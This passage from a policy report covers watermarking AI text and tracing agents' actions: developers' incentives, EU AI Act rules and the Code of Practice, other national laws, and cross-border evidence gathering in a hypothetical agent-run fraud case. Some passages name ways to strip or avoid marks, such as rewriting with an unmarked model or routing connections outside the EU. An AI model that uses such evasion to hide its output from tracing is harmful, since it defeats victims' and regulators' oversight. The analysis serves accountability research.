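These companies often decide whether the text carries a mark. On OpenAI's API they can leave it off, and an operator can remove Claude's by having an open-weight model that adds no mark rewrite the text. ArentFox Schiff says providers must forbid removal in their terms of use. This ban will influence a large company with lawyers more than a spammer.

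Developers and honest resellers both benefit from exposing substitution. A customer with access to the detector could use a watermark to check that a service sold as "GPT" really is GPT. Fingerprinting works without the seller's help. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a fingerprinting method for coding agents, called LIDAR. The tester first records how known models behave on a set of coding tasks in a particular harness, then runs the suspect service on such tasks and looks for the closest match. A reseller that passes could advertise the result, and one that refuses the test would at least look suspicious.

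### A game between two developers

The OpenAI survey asked users what they would do if ChatGPT had a watermark and a rival didn't. The rival's choice matters because customers who dislike watermarks can avoid them only if somebody sells text without them. A two-developer game with invented payoffs illustrates this.

| | Rival marks | Rival doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer marks** | 2 for each | −4 for the developer, 3 for the rival |
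| **Developer doesn't mark** | 3 for the developer, −4 for the rival | 0 for each |

If both companies mark their agents' actions, neither loses customers to the other and both gain from greater public trust. A company that marks alone loses customers to its rival.

If the rival marks, the developer gets 2 by marking and 3 by not marking. If the rival doesn't mark, the developer gets −4 by marking and 0 by not marking. Not marking is better in both cases, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so neither marks and both get 0. Each would have got 2 if both had marked.

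If a regulator fines companies that don't mark, the expected fine *F* is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 30 with a 10% chance of enforcement gives *F* = 3. The developer's payoff for not marking falls to 3 − *F* if the rival marks and to −*F* if the rival doesn't.

- If *F* is below 1, not marking is still better whatever the rival does.
- If *F* is between 1 and 4, each company prefers to do what the other does. Joint marking is then stable, because 2 is more than 3 − *F*, but so is joint refusal, because −*F* is more than −4.
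- If *F* is above 4, marking is better whatever the rival does.

In the middle range, the choice depends on what a company expects. If it thinks that its rival will mark with probability *q*, marking pays when

2*q* − 4(1 − *q*) > (3 − *F*)*q* − *F*(1 − *q*),

which simplifies to *q* > (4 − *F*)/3. With an expected fine of 2, the company needs to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival. With a fine of 3, one-third is enough. A public commitment such as the EU code, with around 190 signatories, can therefore be useful even if it adds nothing to the fine, because it makes each company more confident that the others will mark.

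Companies that compete for years might keep marking even without the threat of a fine. If each marks only as long as its rival does, cheating earns 3 once and then 0, while cooperating earns 2 every year. Cooperating is more profitable if a company values profit next year at more than a third of the same profit this year. But this works only if companies notice when a rival cheats. Only the key holder can test for a mark, so a company might not notice that its rival had weakened the rival's own mark.

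The fine also has to apply to both developers. If one is beyond the regulator's reach, it will still prefer not to mark, and the other will then mark only if its expected fine is above 4. Willison argued similarly in 2024 that with several good models on the market, a watermark on one of them was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage.

### Reasons to mark, and whether they extend to actions

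Legal certainty is the incentive that has visibly led developers to accept traceability. A company that follows an agreed code knows roughly what a regulator expects and can plan its products accordingly. OpenAI has argued in support of the EU's code that clear rules give companies the certainty to keep building. Developers have little such incentive to mark agents' actions, because the Commission's guidelines leave most of them out, and marking clicks and commands would bring no legal protection.

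Developers also want to stop competitors from copying their models. A competitor can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. If those answers carry a watermark, the new model may learn the watermark's favoured word choices, and its own output will show traces of the mark. Parimi and colleagues present TextSeal partly as protection against this. The developer can test large amounts of the suspect model's output, so it doesn't need a strong signal in each answer.

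Watermarks on an agent's actions can also protect it against copying. Ji and colleagues cite AgentWM and ActHook as watermarks for this purpose, and *LoRo-Mark* has a similar aim. But a mark that detects copies may be useless to a victim trying to trace an action. Like ActHook, *LoRo-Mark* keeps its mark out of ordinary runs, in a separate branch of the agent's behaviour. In its tests, the marked agent scored exactly the same as the unmarked one because ordinary tasks never triggered the mark. A developer can therefore protect its property without making ordinary actions traceable. AgentWM is more promising for tracing because it marks everyday work.

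A developer might also want to prove that a harmful act came from somebody else's model. Suppose that other evidence makes it an even bet that GPT wrote a threatening message, and that OpenAI's detector finds no mark. If the message is unedited, marked if GPT wrote it, and 200 tokens long, the detector would miss a GPT message about 20% of the time. The chance that GPT wrote it falls from 50% to

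0.20 / (0.20 + 0.99) ≈ 17%.

With 400 tokens and a 5% miss rate, it falls to about 5%. If someone has replaced a quarter of the words, it falls only to 46%, which is too high to clear anyone. A match with another company's watermark would be much better evidence, so this benefit depends on rivals watermarking their output too.

The argument is even weaker for actions, because few of them could carry a detectable mark. The developer's own logs would be a better defence, provided an outsider could verify that they were complete.

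The last motive is to keep a model's own output out of the training data for the next one. A developer collecting web pages for training can discard those that carry its mark. Suppose it collects a billion pages of about 200 tokens each, and its own model wrote 5% of them. A detector that catches 80% of the model's pages with a 1% false positive rate would remove 40 million of them, along with 9.5 million others. That error rate would be intolerable if the detector were used to accuse people, but losing 1% of the other pages hardly matters for training. The developer can run this test privately, so it has a reason to mark text but not to give victims a detector. This motive also gives it little reason to mark agents' actions, since it already knows which logs its own agents produced, and their clicks on other companies' websites rarely end up in training data.

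Marking actions may therefore be a different game from marking text. Suppose joint marking gives each developer a payoff of −1, because the engineering is harder and traced harm brings complaints, and the other payoffs stay the same. Both developers would then prefer the 0 they get when neither marks, so they have no reason to seek an agreement. Even if its rival marks, a developer gets −1 by marking and 3 − *F* by refusing, so marking is the better choice only if the expected fine, *F*, exceeds 4. For most agent actions, the expected fine today is zero.

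## What the law requires to be marked

Developers risk no fine for leaving an agent's clicks unmarked, because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers only interactions with people and content people can see or hear. The Act divides the duties between "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally, as an agent's operator usually does. A company that builds a shopping agent on Claude and sells it under its own brand is the provider of that agent, even though Anthropic trained the model.

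Most of the detail on agents is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on July 20. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the authorities that impose fines will probably follow the guidelines.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

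Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to design their agents so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under paragraph 31 of the guidelines, agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things must also disclose the person they are acting for. When a provider can't predict whom an agent will contact, as is often the case, it must build the agent to identify itself as an AI whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

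People have to be able to see or hear the disclosure, so a watermark isn't enough. One of the Commission's examples is a label at the top of an agent's email. The Commission also suggests storing credentials for agents in the EU's digital identity wallets, so that a recipient could check an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do.

This disclosure could help a victim more than a watermark, because it names the customer and requires no detector. But it doesn't reveal the model, and a fraudster will try to make the agent omit the disclosure. The duty to name the customer also has a weak legal basis. The Act itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI, so a company could argue in court that the Commission has added a requirement.

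### Which outputs need a hidden mark

Under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) interpreted the Act as also requiring a mark that people can understand. The Commission's later guidelines limited providers' duty to machine-readable marks, although operators must visibly label deepfakes and some published text.

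Paragraph 63 applies the rule to agents. If an agent's action produces content that people perceive, such as an email, the provider must mark that content. The provider doesn't have to mark the agent's reasoning between steps or actions that people aren't meant to perceive directly. The Commission's examples of such actions are web requests and browser actions.

Paragraph 68 excludes several other outputs:

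- source code, including database queries, configuration files and comments that form an integral part of the code
- messages that only machines read, such as those between two agents
- very short outputs, such as single words, image captions and button labels
- intermediate material in closed industrial or production processes, although the finished text, image, audio or video still needs a mark.

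Light editing is exempt too. The Commission counts grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and AI translation as standard editing, but summaries must be marked. So an agent could translate a fraudulent letter into ten languages without the law requiring a watermark, though Claude would add one anyway.

The mark doesn't have to identify anybody. Under paragraph 94 of the guidance, the duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator to comply with it. A developer that gave each customer a separate watermark key would probably go against this guidance.

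### Open-source systems and bare models

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not from Article 50. Someone who releases a complete open-source chatbot or agent must therefore follow the same disclosure and marking rules as a company that sells one.

Under paragraphs 24 and 27, the rules apply to systems, not to models on their own. A developer that publishes only a model's weights has supplied a component, and the Commission encourages such developers to build in marking but doesn't require it. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, marking may form part of the separate measures their developers must take to reduce that risk.

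The duty then falls on whoever turns the model into a product. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that European companies increasingly use Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi for some of their work, and that Siemens is integrating Alibaba's Qwen into its software for managing product development. If Siemens sells that software under its own name and Alibaba supplies only the model, Siemens rather than Alibaba has to ensure that the text the software writes for people is marked.

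This makes sense legally, since the company selling the product controls the sampler. But it also means each company has a different mark, as Hof describes, so a match will identify the product's provider more readily than the model family.

### How good the mark and the detector must be

Providers must meet four requirements, which paragraph 79 defines:

- **Effective:** the provider can detect its marks, and people can use the result to recognise its AI content.
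- **Reliable:** the detector distinguishes that content from other material under normal conditions.
- **Robust:** it still does so after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** detection works across different companies' systems, whatever kind of mark each one uses.

These requirements apply only as far as they are technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A provider doesn't have to use experimental methods, but it must update its marks as better methods mature. It can't excuse a poor mark by citing a lack of skill or money, because feasibility doesn't depend on the individual provider's resources.

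None of this sets a threshold that a watermark must meet. *Transparency as Architecture* argued in March that a provider couldn't tell from the regulation alone whether its watermark was good enough, and the final guidelines still contain no error rates. OpenAI's text watermark fades quickly when the text is edited, but whether it counts as "robust" depends on what other companies can achieve. A regulator would therefore need comparable tests of different companies' watermarks before it could fine anyone for a weak one.

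To comply, a mark must come with a means of detecting it. Paragraph 75 requires the detector to be available to people who might see the content, and its result to be readable by humans. Paragraph 76 states a preference for public, standardised detectors that ideally run on a person's own device. Until standards exist, companies may use their own detectors or a shared service. The preference for public detectors is hard to reconcile with today's text watermarks, whose keys have to stay secret.

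A few narrow exemptions apply. A car's navigation system may need only metadata if its output can't leave the system. Strictly technical business documents can go unmarked if only a limited group of staff will read them and safeguards keep them inside the organisation. Live content in a game may be exempt if nobody records it, marking isn't feasible and players know that AI generates it.

### Dates and fines

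The marking duty began on August 2, 2026, for new systems. Systems already on the market had until December 2, which probably explains why Anthropic added a text watermark to Haiku 4.5 so late. The duty to disclose that an agent is an AI had no grace period. Nobody has to mark text generated before August 2.

A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized company, the limit is the lower of the two. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks up to €60,000. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) corrects Chinese reports that put the maximum at 7%. That figure applies to prohibited practices, including generating intimate images of people without their consent, a ban that also took effect on December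 2 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

National authorities will do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The EU's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the model and the system, as Anthropic does with the Claude app, or when the system is part of one of the largest online platforms or search engines. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, so a person who receives an unmarked AI email could prompt an investigation, though they would first need some reason to think an AI wrote it.

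### The Code of Practice, measure by measure

Companies that want more precise instructions can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which six independent experts drafted. Section 1 is for providers, and the table shows which of its measures a signatory must follow.

| Measure | What signatories do | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Marking | Add signed metadata to files that can hold it, plus an invisible watermark; plain text needs only the watermark | Yes |
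| 1.2 Keeping marks | Preserve existing metadata, forbid others to remove it and offer no tools for evading marks | Yes |
| 1.3 Details of origin | Record the company, system and time, and possibly the model and version | No |
| 1.4 Visible labels | Give users a simple way to add one | No |
| 2.1 Detection | Provide a detector for every kind of mark they use | Yes |
| 2.2 Forensic detection | Look for AI content that has lost its mark | No |
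| 2.3 Results | Present results clearly and state which technique produced them | Yes |
| 2.4 Guidance | Help people choose and use detectors | No |
| 3.1–3.3 Quality | Make marks and detectors effective, reliable and robust | Yes |
| 3.4 Interoperability | Connect their detectors with other companies' by February 2, 2027 | Yes |
| 3.5 Research | Help to improve the technology | No |
| 4.1–4.4 Compliance | Keep documentation, test regularly, train staff and cooperate with authorities | Yes |

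Under Measure 1.1, the marking a text needs depends on its format. A report that an agent saves as a PDF needs both signed metadata and a watermark. The same report pasted into a chat needs only the watermark, because plain text can't hold metadata.

Text shorter than 200 tokens doesn't need a watermark either, which leaves a large gap for agents. If an agent posts 500 comments of 60 tokens each, the Code doesn't require a watermark in any of them, even though their combined 30,000 tokens would be more than enough for a pooled test. But a message's length usually can't be known before it is generated, so developers that watermark by default probably mark short messages too.

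Measure 1.2 gives metadata more protection than watermarks, although a watermark is the only mark on the plain text that agents send. Signatories must forbid customers from removing metadata, but the Code doesn't require them to forbid rewording a text to remove its watermark.

The Code makes logging optional, although logs have been the most useful evidence in the cases described so far. A signatory may record its outputs to look up a disputed text later, but it must then give users some control over what it records and for how long. A malicious operator could use that control to avoid being found. The Code also creates no general duty to keep prompts or usage records. These limits protect ordinary users' privacy, but they make tracing depend on whatever logs a company keeps for security or other reasons.

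Only Measure 1.3 calls for naming the developer, and it is voluntary. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, interprets the measure as referring to C2PA, the media standard whose privacy risks WITNESS described, and to a related standard, CAWG. Neither standard would put the developer's name in the plain text of an email. However, each of today's text watermarks points to one developer, which is more identification than the law requires.

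Under measure 2.1, signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts for now, but they must offer free, unlimited tests to police, regulators, journalists and independent researchers, among others. An investigator can also ask for a digitally signed result with a timestamp and a hash of the tested text, which would help show later that nobody had altered the evidence. The signatory must delete the submitted text immediately after the test, which makes it safer for police to submit messages containing informants' names.

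Measure 3.3 covers synonym substitution, paraphrasing, repeated translation and deliberate attempts to forge or remove a mark, but it sets no minimum detection rate. Until the field agrees on standard tests, signatories use their own and report the results, so the problem that *Transparency as Architecture* raised remains.

Measure 3.4 could change tracing the most. One option is a common interface that passes a text to several companies' detectors. This would save an investigator from writing to each company, but testing many keys would still risk false matches. Another option is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use. An investigator who found one could run one test instead of dozens. But a public mark is easier to forge or remove, and in plain text it would leave less room for the main watermark. Companies may also form a shared service or find another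 solution with a comparable effect.

Section 2 of the Code concerns operators, who must visibly label deepfakes and any AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An operator whose agent publishes political articles on its own would therefore have to label each one, but not if the agent only drafts them for an editor.

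### Who has signed

The European Commission listed 266 organisations as signatories as of November 18. Of these, 103 had signed Section 1 and 219 Section 2, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have signed Section 1.

xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, appear in neither section. Lenovo was the only Chinese company that 虎嗅网 found named among the signatories in August. This matters for tracing because Chinese open-weight models are popular with people who build their own agents, and a model's developer can help all of them by supplying a watermark that works with its model. The Code allows model developers to sign for exactly this purpose.

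A company that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with the law and show by other means that it does, for example by comparing its measures with those in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information. Signatories get a simpler procedure, and an authority may reduce a fine if a company has kept its commitments. But signing doesn't prove compliance, so a tracer can learn little from the number of signatories about how many texts carry a detectable mark.

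### China, California, India and South Korea

China began earlier than the EU. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content and the mandatory technical standard GB 45438-2025 took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI content, including text, and hidden labels in file metadata, which must contain the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. A user can ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months, which may be more useful for tracing than the label.

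California's AI Transparency Act, amended in October 2025, applies from August 2, 2026, to generative AI services with more than a million monthly users. It requires them to mark images, video and audio, but not text, with a hidden disclosure of the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

India's rules for online intermediaries, amended in February 2026, require realistic synthetic audio and visual content to carry a prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata identifying the service used to make it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires companies to tell users about generative AI and label its output. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

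| Law | Media covered | Must the mark name the provider? | Rule for marking an agent's clicks or commands? | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Text, images, audio, video | No | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2, 2026; December 2 for marks from existing systems |
| China's labelling measures | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Yes, in file metadata | No | Set by other laws | September 1, 2025 |
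| California's AI Transparency Act | Images, audio, video | Yes | No | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | August 2, 2026 |
| India's amended rules | Realistic audio and visual content | The metadata must identify the service, where feasible | No | Loss of legal protection for content posted by users | February 20, 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Output of generative AI, including text | No | No | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 | January 22, 2026 |

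China and California require more information about the source than the EU does, but mainly for media files. If an agent types a message into a web form, there is no file to hold the metadata China requires, and California's law doesn't cover text. Among these laws, only the EU's has led to a detailed scheme for hidden marks in plain text. That scheme is weak for tracing because the mark has to show only that an AI wrote the text.

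### One agent task under the EU rules

Suppose a small software company in Lyon asks an agent to find a faster program for converting currencies, email its author a question, request a trial through a web form and add the program to the company's code. The provider follows the Code of Practice.

| Output | Hidden mark required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, page requests and clicks | No | People don't perceive them directly |
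| Reasoning between steps | No | The Commission excludes intermediate processing |
| Summary of 600 tokens, shown to an employee in a chat | Yes, a watermark | It is generated text for a person |
| The same summary as a PDF | Yes, a watermark and signed metadata | The file can hold both |
| Email of 250 tokens to the author | Yes, a watermark | It is generated text for a person |
| Name, company and country in the form | No | They are very short and mostly copy existing facts |
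| Message of 60 tokens in the form | No | It is below the Code's threshold, and plain text can't hold metadata |
| Source code and comments | No | Paragraph 68 excludes them |
| Description of the code change, 300 tokens | Probably | It is prose for people, though a provider might argue that it is part of the code |
| Instructions to a second agent | No | Only machines read them |

The summary might be exempt from the duty as a technical business document if it never leaves the company. The email needs a visible disclosure as well as the watermark, so its recipient should learn that an AI wrote it and was acting for the company in Lyon. The owner of a website that the agent searched gets neither a disclosure nor a watermark, only a server log of unmarked requests, even if the agent overloaded the site.

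The Philadelphia tip was about 40 tokens long, which is also below the Code's threshold, so the Code wouldn't require a watermark if an agent sent the same tip to a European police force today. The agent might still have to disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for, because a detective could read the tip and reply. A visible disclosure like this would have given the detective in the Philadelphia case the information she most needed. It isn't certain, though, that a one-way form counts as interaction. The Commission requires the capacity for a two-way exchange, but it includes brief exchanges and AI content that prompts a human response.

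### Why the Commission left actions out, and the case against

The Commission's reason for this exclusion, in paragraph 67, is that marking is meant to help people tell AI content from other content and so prevent deception and manipulation. Content that nobody perceives can't deceive people in this way. In its May draft guidelines, the European Commission (2026) also excluded some outputs for the broader reason that they posed an "insignificantly low" risk of misinformation, fraud or consumer deception. The final guidelines no longer give that as a general reason for exclusion.

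The wording of the Act supports leaving out clicks. Article 50(2) covers audio, images, video and text, and the Commission reads this list as exhaustive. Including clicks would therefore probably require a change in the law. Source code is a harder case because it is text and programmers read it, so a court could conclude that the Act covers it even though the Commission has excluded it. Excluding code makes little practical difference, though, because code can rarely carry a detectable watermark.

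There is also a technical argument against requiring a watermark in every action, since the Act requires only what is technically feasible. Developers would have had to change how their agents behave to produce marks that most victims couldn't test.

But hidden actions can still deceive people. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* (Chan, 2025) gives the example of agents that like and share posts on social media. People may mistake these likes and shares for genuine opinion. Suppose 5,000 agents like a post and one writes a 250-token comment. The EU rules require a watermark only for the comment, because the Commission asks whether people perceive an action directly, and they see only the effect of the likes. Yet the number of likes may influence far more readers than the comment. The same applies to votes, star ratings and downloads.

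Chan hoped the Code of Practice would clarify this with voluntary measures, but Section 1 of the final Code contains none for actions. A watermark couldn't have solved his problem, because a like is a single choice and can't carry one. A platform would need some other way to know that an account belongs to an agent, such as a signature on its requests. It could then show readers how many likes came from agents.

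The Commission's reason also doesn't address harm that involves no deception. If an agent deletes data from a server, the server's owner needs to know whom to contact, rather than how to tell AI text from human text. Article 50 was not written to identify that contact. Laws on hacking and liability may already cover the damage, but they help only once somebody has identified the person responsible, which tracing is supposed to make possible.

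Extending the rules to everyone an agent affects would be difficult. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that when a company's agent can use many tools, even identifying all the affected people is a serious engineering problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the Act's transparency rules are easier to apply to a single decision than to an agent that makes hundreds or thousands of linked decisions in one task. A notice for every step would overwhelm people with messages.

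A narrower duty would avoid much of this. The EU could require commercial agents to sign web requests that change something on another party's system, such as requests to post, buy or delete, and exempt ordinary page views. Honest operators could do this with existing technology, and site owners could ignore the signatures until something went wrong. The rule wouldn't stop intruders, and it would reveal the model behind an agent only if the signed information had to name the model.

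## Enforcing a marking duty across borders

Suppose an agent emails a furniture maker in Nantes, pretending to be its timber supplier, and persuades the furniture maker to pay €40,000 into a new bank account. The agent sends twelve emails of about 250 tokens each. The man who runs it lives in Brazil and rents it from a British reseller. The reseller built the agent on an American developer's model and sells it under its own name.

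The French police have to preserve the evidence, find out whose model wrote the emails and get the account records that lead to the man in Brazil. A regulator may also want to fine whoever should have marked the text. France can do a little of this alone, but most of it depends on companies and governments abroad.

### Preserving the evidence

The furniture maker can save its own emails, and their headers may lead the police to the reseller's mail server. Securing the companies' logs is more urgent, because a company may delete them before anyone asks for them.

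Since August 18, 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let judges and prosecutors in one member state send orders directly to a company's office or legal representative in another. A preservation order makes the company keep the specified data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30 (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, *The EU’s E-Evidence Legal Framework*, 2026). The authorities should request the data within that time. Judge-Raza's guide for American companies, *EU e-Evidence* (2026), points out that preservation is less likely than disclosure to conflict with American law because the company doesn't show the data to anyone.

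If a company has no EU office or representative, France can use the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime. Its members run contact points around the clock and can ask one another to have data preserved quickly. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). All four countries in the Nantes case are also parties.

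### Asking developers to test the emails

The police don't need a treaty or a court order to test the emails for a watermark, because they already have the emails and the test discloses nothing about any customer. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must offer the police free tests. The twelve emails contain about 3,000 tokens, so with the green-list watermark described earlier, they would score about 16 standard deviations above unmarked text, which is conclusive even if the police test dozens of keys.

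The police should ask for the tests early. Until a match points to the American developer, they don't know to send it a preservation order, and the developer has no reason to keep the logs for them.

### Marking worldwide or only in the EU

If the model is Claude, the emails probably carry a watermark, because Anthropic can't yet reliably limit its watermark to one region and so applies it worldwide. Emails written by an OpenAI model probably don't carry one, because OpenAI marks text by default only for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and the British reseller would have had to turn marking on.

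Victims need marking to depend on the reader's location, but OpenAI's policy depends on the writer's. Suppose that 60% of the GPT-written fraudulent emails sent to French companies come from outside the EU and carry no mark, while the other 40% are marked. A detector that catches 80% of marked text would catch only 32% of all these emails (0.4 × 80%). A negative result would be very weak evidence that GPT didn't write an email, because the detector would miss about two in three GPT emails. A fraudster in the EU could also avoid the mark by routing his connection through a non-EU country.

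Marking text only when the writer is in the EU may not satisfy the law. The AI Act also applies to foreign providers whose output people use in the EU, and the Commission's exception for unforeseeable use covers only systems that are not on the EU market, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT. A regulator could therefore argue that text from a ChatGPT user in São Paulo needs a mark if he sends it to Nantes. OpenAI could reply that the duty concerns the service it offers in Europe, and that it can't know where people send their text. If the regulator won, OpenAI would probably have to mark everything, because almost any text could end up in the EU.

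There are reasons to start small, though. Rijo reports that OpenAI wants "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", which is sensible for a mark so easy to lose. People in Brazil also had no say in a European law that changes how their software writes. Anthropic's policy of marking worldwide is better for tracing, but it may not last, since Anthropic describes it as its approach "at launch" and says it is still evaluating others. If it finds a reliable way to limit the mark to Europe, unhappy customers elsewhere will give it a reason to do so.

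### Getting the developer's records

Suppose the police find the American developer's mark, and a French judge wants the developer's logs. The traditional method is mutual legal assistance, in which France asks the US government for help, and American authorities get the records under American law and send them to France. This can take months, according to DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026). Lawfare reports that the US Justice Department and Europol, the EU's police agency, agree that their 2010 treaty can't handle the number of requests promptly.

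The police can also send a request directly to the company. EUbusiness explains that American companies answer such requests voluntarily, under their own policies, and that US law forbids them from giving foreign authorities the content of communications.

Under the e-Evidence Regulation, the judge can send a production order to the developer's EU office. The developer then has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours if someone's life or safety is in immediate danger. The office will often be in Ireland, where most large foreign technology companies have theirs, so The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) predicts that the country will play a central part in other countries' investigations.

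The requirements for an order depend on the data sought. A prosecutor can demand a customer's name and contact details in any criminal case. A judge must approve an order for prompts, outputs or records of when the customer used the service, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Fraud in France meets this threshold, with a maximum of five years. Irish authorities may receive notice of such an order and can object to it, for example to protect press freedom.

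Not all EU countries were ready when the regulation took effect. Companies can name their EU contact only under national laws, which member states had to pass by February 2026. In March, the Commission opened proceedings against 22 countries that had not reported complete laws. DFRLab reports that Ireland passed its law on July 15, about a month before the first orders could arrive. Judge-Raza expects temporary workarounds and delays in some countries.

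### Whether the EU's rules cover an AI company's logs

If an AI company doesn't let users communicate with one another, the e-Evidence Regulation probably covers it only if it stores or processes data for them and storage is "a defining component" of the service, according to the definition published by the Government of Ireland. Law firms interpret this differently. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) lists AI chatbots among the covered services but adds that companies have to assess their position case by case. Reed Smith says that incidental data processing isn't enough, and Bird & Bird says the rules don't cover online software if storage isn't an essential feature.

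A chat app that saves a user's conversations and files seems to qualify. An API that receives a prompt, returns an answer and keeps a copy for a few weeks to detect abuse may not, because the company keeps the copy for its own use, not as a service to the customer. Agents mostly use APIs, so the American developer could argue that the order doesn't bind it. The British reseller would find that harder to argue if its agent stores each customer's contacts, tasks and past emails.

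The regulation also doesn't require a company to create or keep logs before it receives an order. It doesn't permit live monitoring either, so the police can't use a production order to watch the agent while it is still emailing other victims.

### The conflict with American law

Even if the order binds the developer, the US Stored Communications Act may forbid it to hand over content. It is less clear whether the act protects text that a customer's software sends to a model, since nobody is writing to another person, but a cautious developer would probably object. A French court would then weigh the two countries' interests, including how closely each is connected with the case, and could uphold, change or withdraw the order. If the court upheld it, the developer might have to choose between breaking American law and risking a European fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

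An agreement between governments could remove the conflict. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, allows the US to sign agreements that let foreign police order data directly from American companies. Britain has one, so British police investigating the reseller could obtain evidence that French police can't. The EU and the US have been negotiating one since 2019. DFRLab, drawing on meetings of officials, companies and researchers, reports that the talks were well advanced before the US administration changed in 2025 and were frozen in 2026. It links the freeze to wider disputes, including American demands for control of Greenland. A ministerial meeting planned for June disappeared from the public calendar without explanation.

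Britain's agreement has problems too. According to Lawfare, reports that Britain had issued a secret order to Apple raised fears that such agreements do too little to protect Americans' privacy and security. The US might therefore be reluctant to give 27 more countries the same access.

The customer's account details are easier to obtain than the prompts. But in the Nantes case, the American developer's customer is the British reseller, so the developer's account records contain the reseller's name, not the fraudster's. The judge has to start again with the reseller. If the reseller has many EU customers, it must have an EU representative who can receive a production order. Otherwise France has to ask Britain for help and, once the reseller's records identify the fraudster, ask Brazil as well. If each government took four months, the inquiry would last most of a year.

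### Two treaties that might help later

The Budapest Convention's second protocol would let police ask companies in other member countries directly for a customer's account details. It would also speed up cooperation between governments on traffic data and in emergencies, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts second additional protocol on electronic evidence*. In the Nantes case, the French police could use it to get the Brazilian customer's name from the reseller, but not his prompts.

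The protocol opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to take effect. Hungary's was the third, in February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX*. Costa Rica's was the fourth, according to CADE's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. Once in effect, the protocol will bind only countries that have ratified it.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually be a basis for cooperation with countries outside the Budapest Convention, including China. It covers electronic evidence of serious crimes in general, so it could in principle apply to an AI company's logs. According to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, the convention needs 40 parties to take effect. By September 2026, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, according to the page *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*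 in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Its signatories, about 80 in all, included France, Britain, Brazil and China, but not the United States.

Ratification doesn't guarantee quick help either. Vietnam declared that the convention doesn't apply directly in its courts and that Vietnam will implement it through agreements with other countries and on the basis of reciprocity. The members also haven't yet agreed on how their conference will work. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that talks in January failed mainly over the role of civil society groups. These groups matter because a treaty for sharing evidence of fraud can also help a government find its critics. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, warns that a UN meeting this coming January on a possible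 protocol gives Russia another chance to promote state control of information.

| Instrument | Status | Time | Does it cover an AI company's logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | In use | Often months | Yes, if the other country's law allows its authorities to obtain them |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Britain has one; EU talks are frozen | No direct access for France | Potentially, including prompts |
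| EU e-Evidence Regulation | In force since August 18, 2026 | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency | Probably for chat services that store conversations; doubtful for many APIs |
| Budapest Convention's second protocol | Four of five ratifications by spring 2026 | Not usable at that point | Account details through direct requests, but not prompts |
| UN cybercrime convention | Three of 40 ratifications by September 2026 | Not usable yet | In principle, in serious criminal cases |

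### Whom a regulator can fine

The man in Brazil has committed fraud, but he probably hasn't broken the EU's marking rules, because his emails are neither deepfakes nor published text. The duty to mark them falls on the reseller, which sells the agent under its own name, not on the American developer, which only supplied the model. Each email is long enough to need a watermark under the code.

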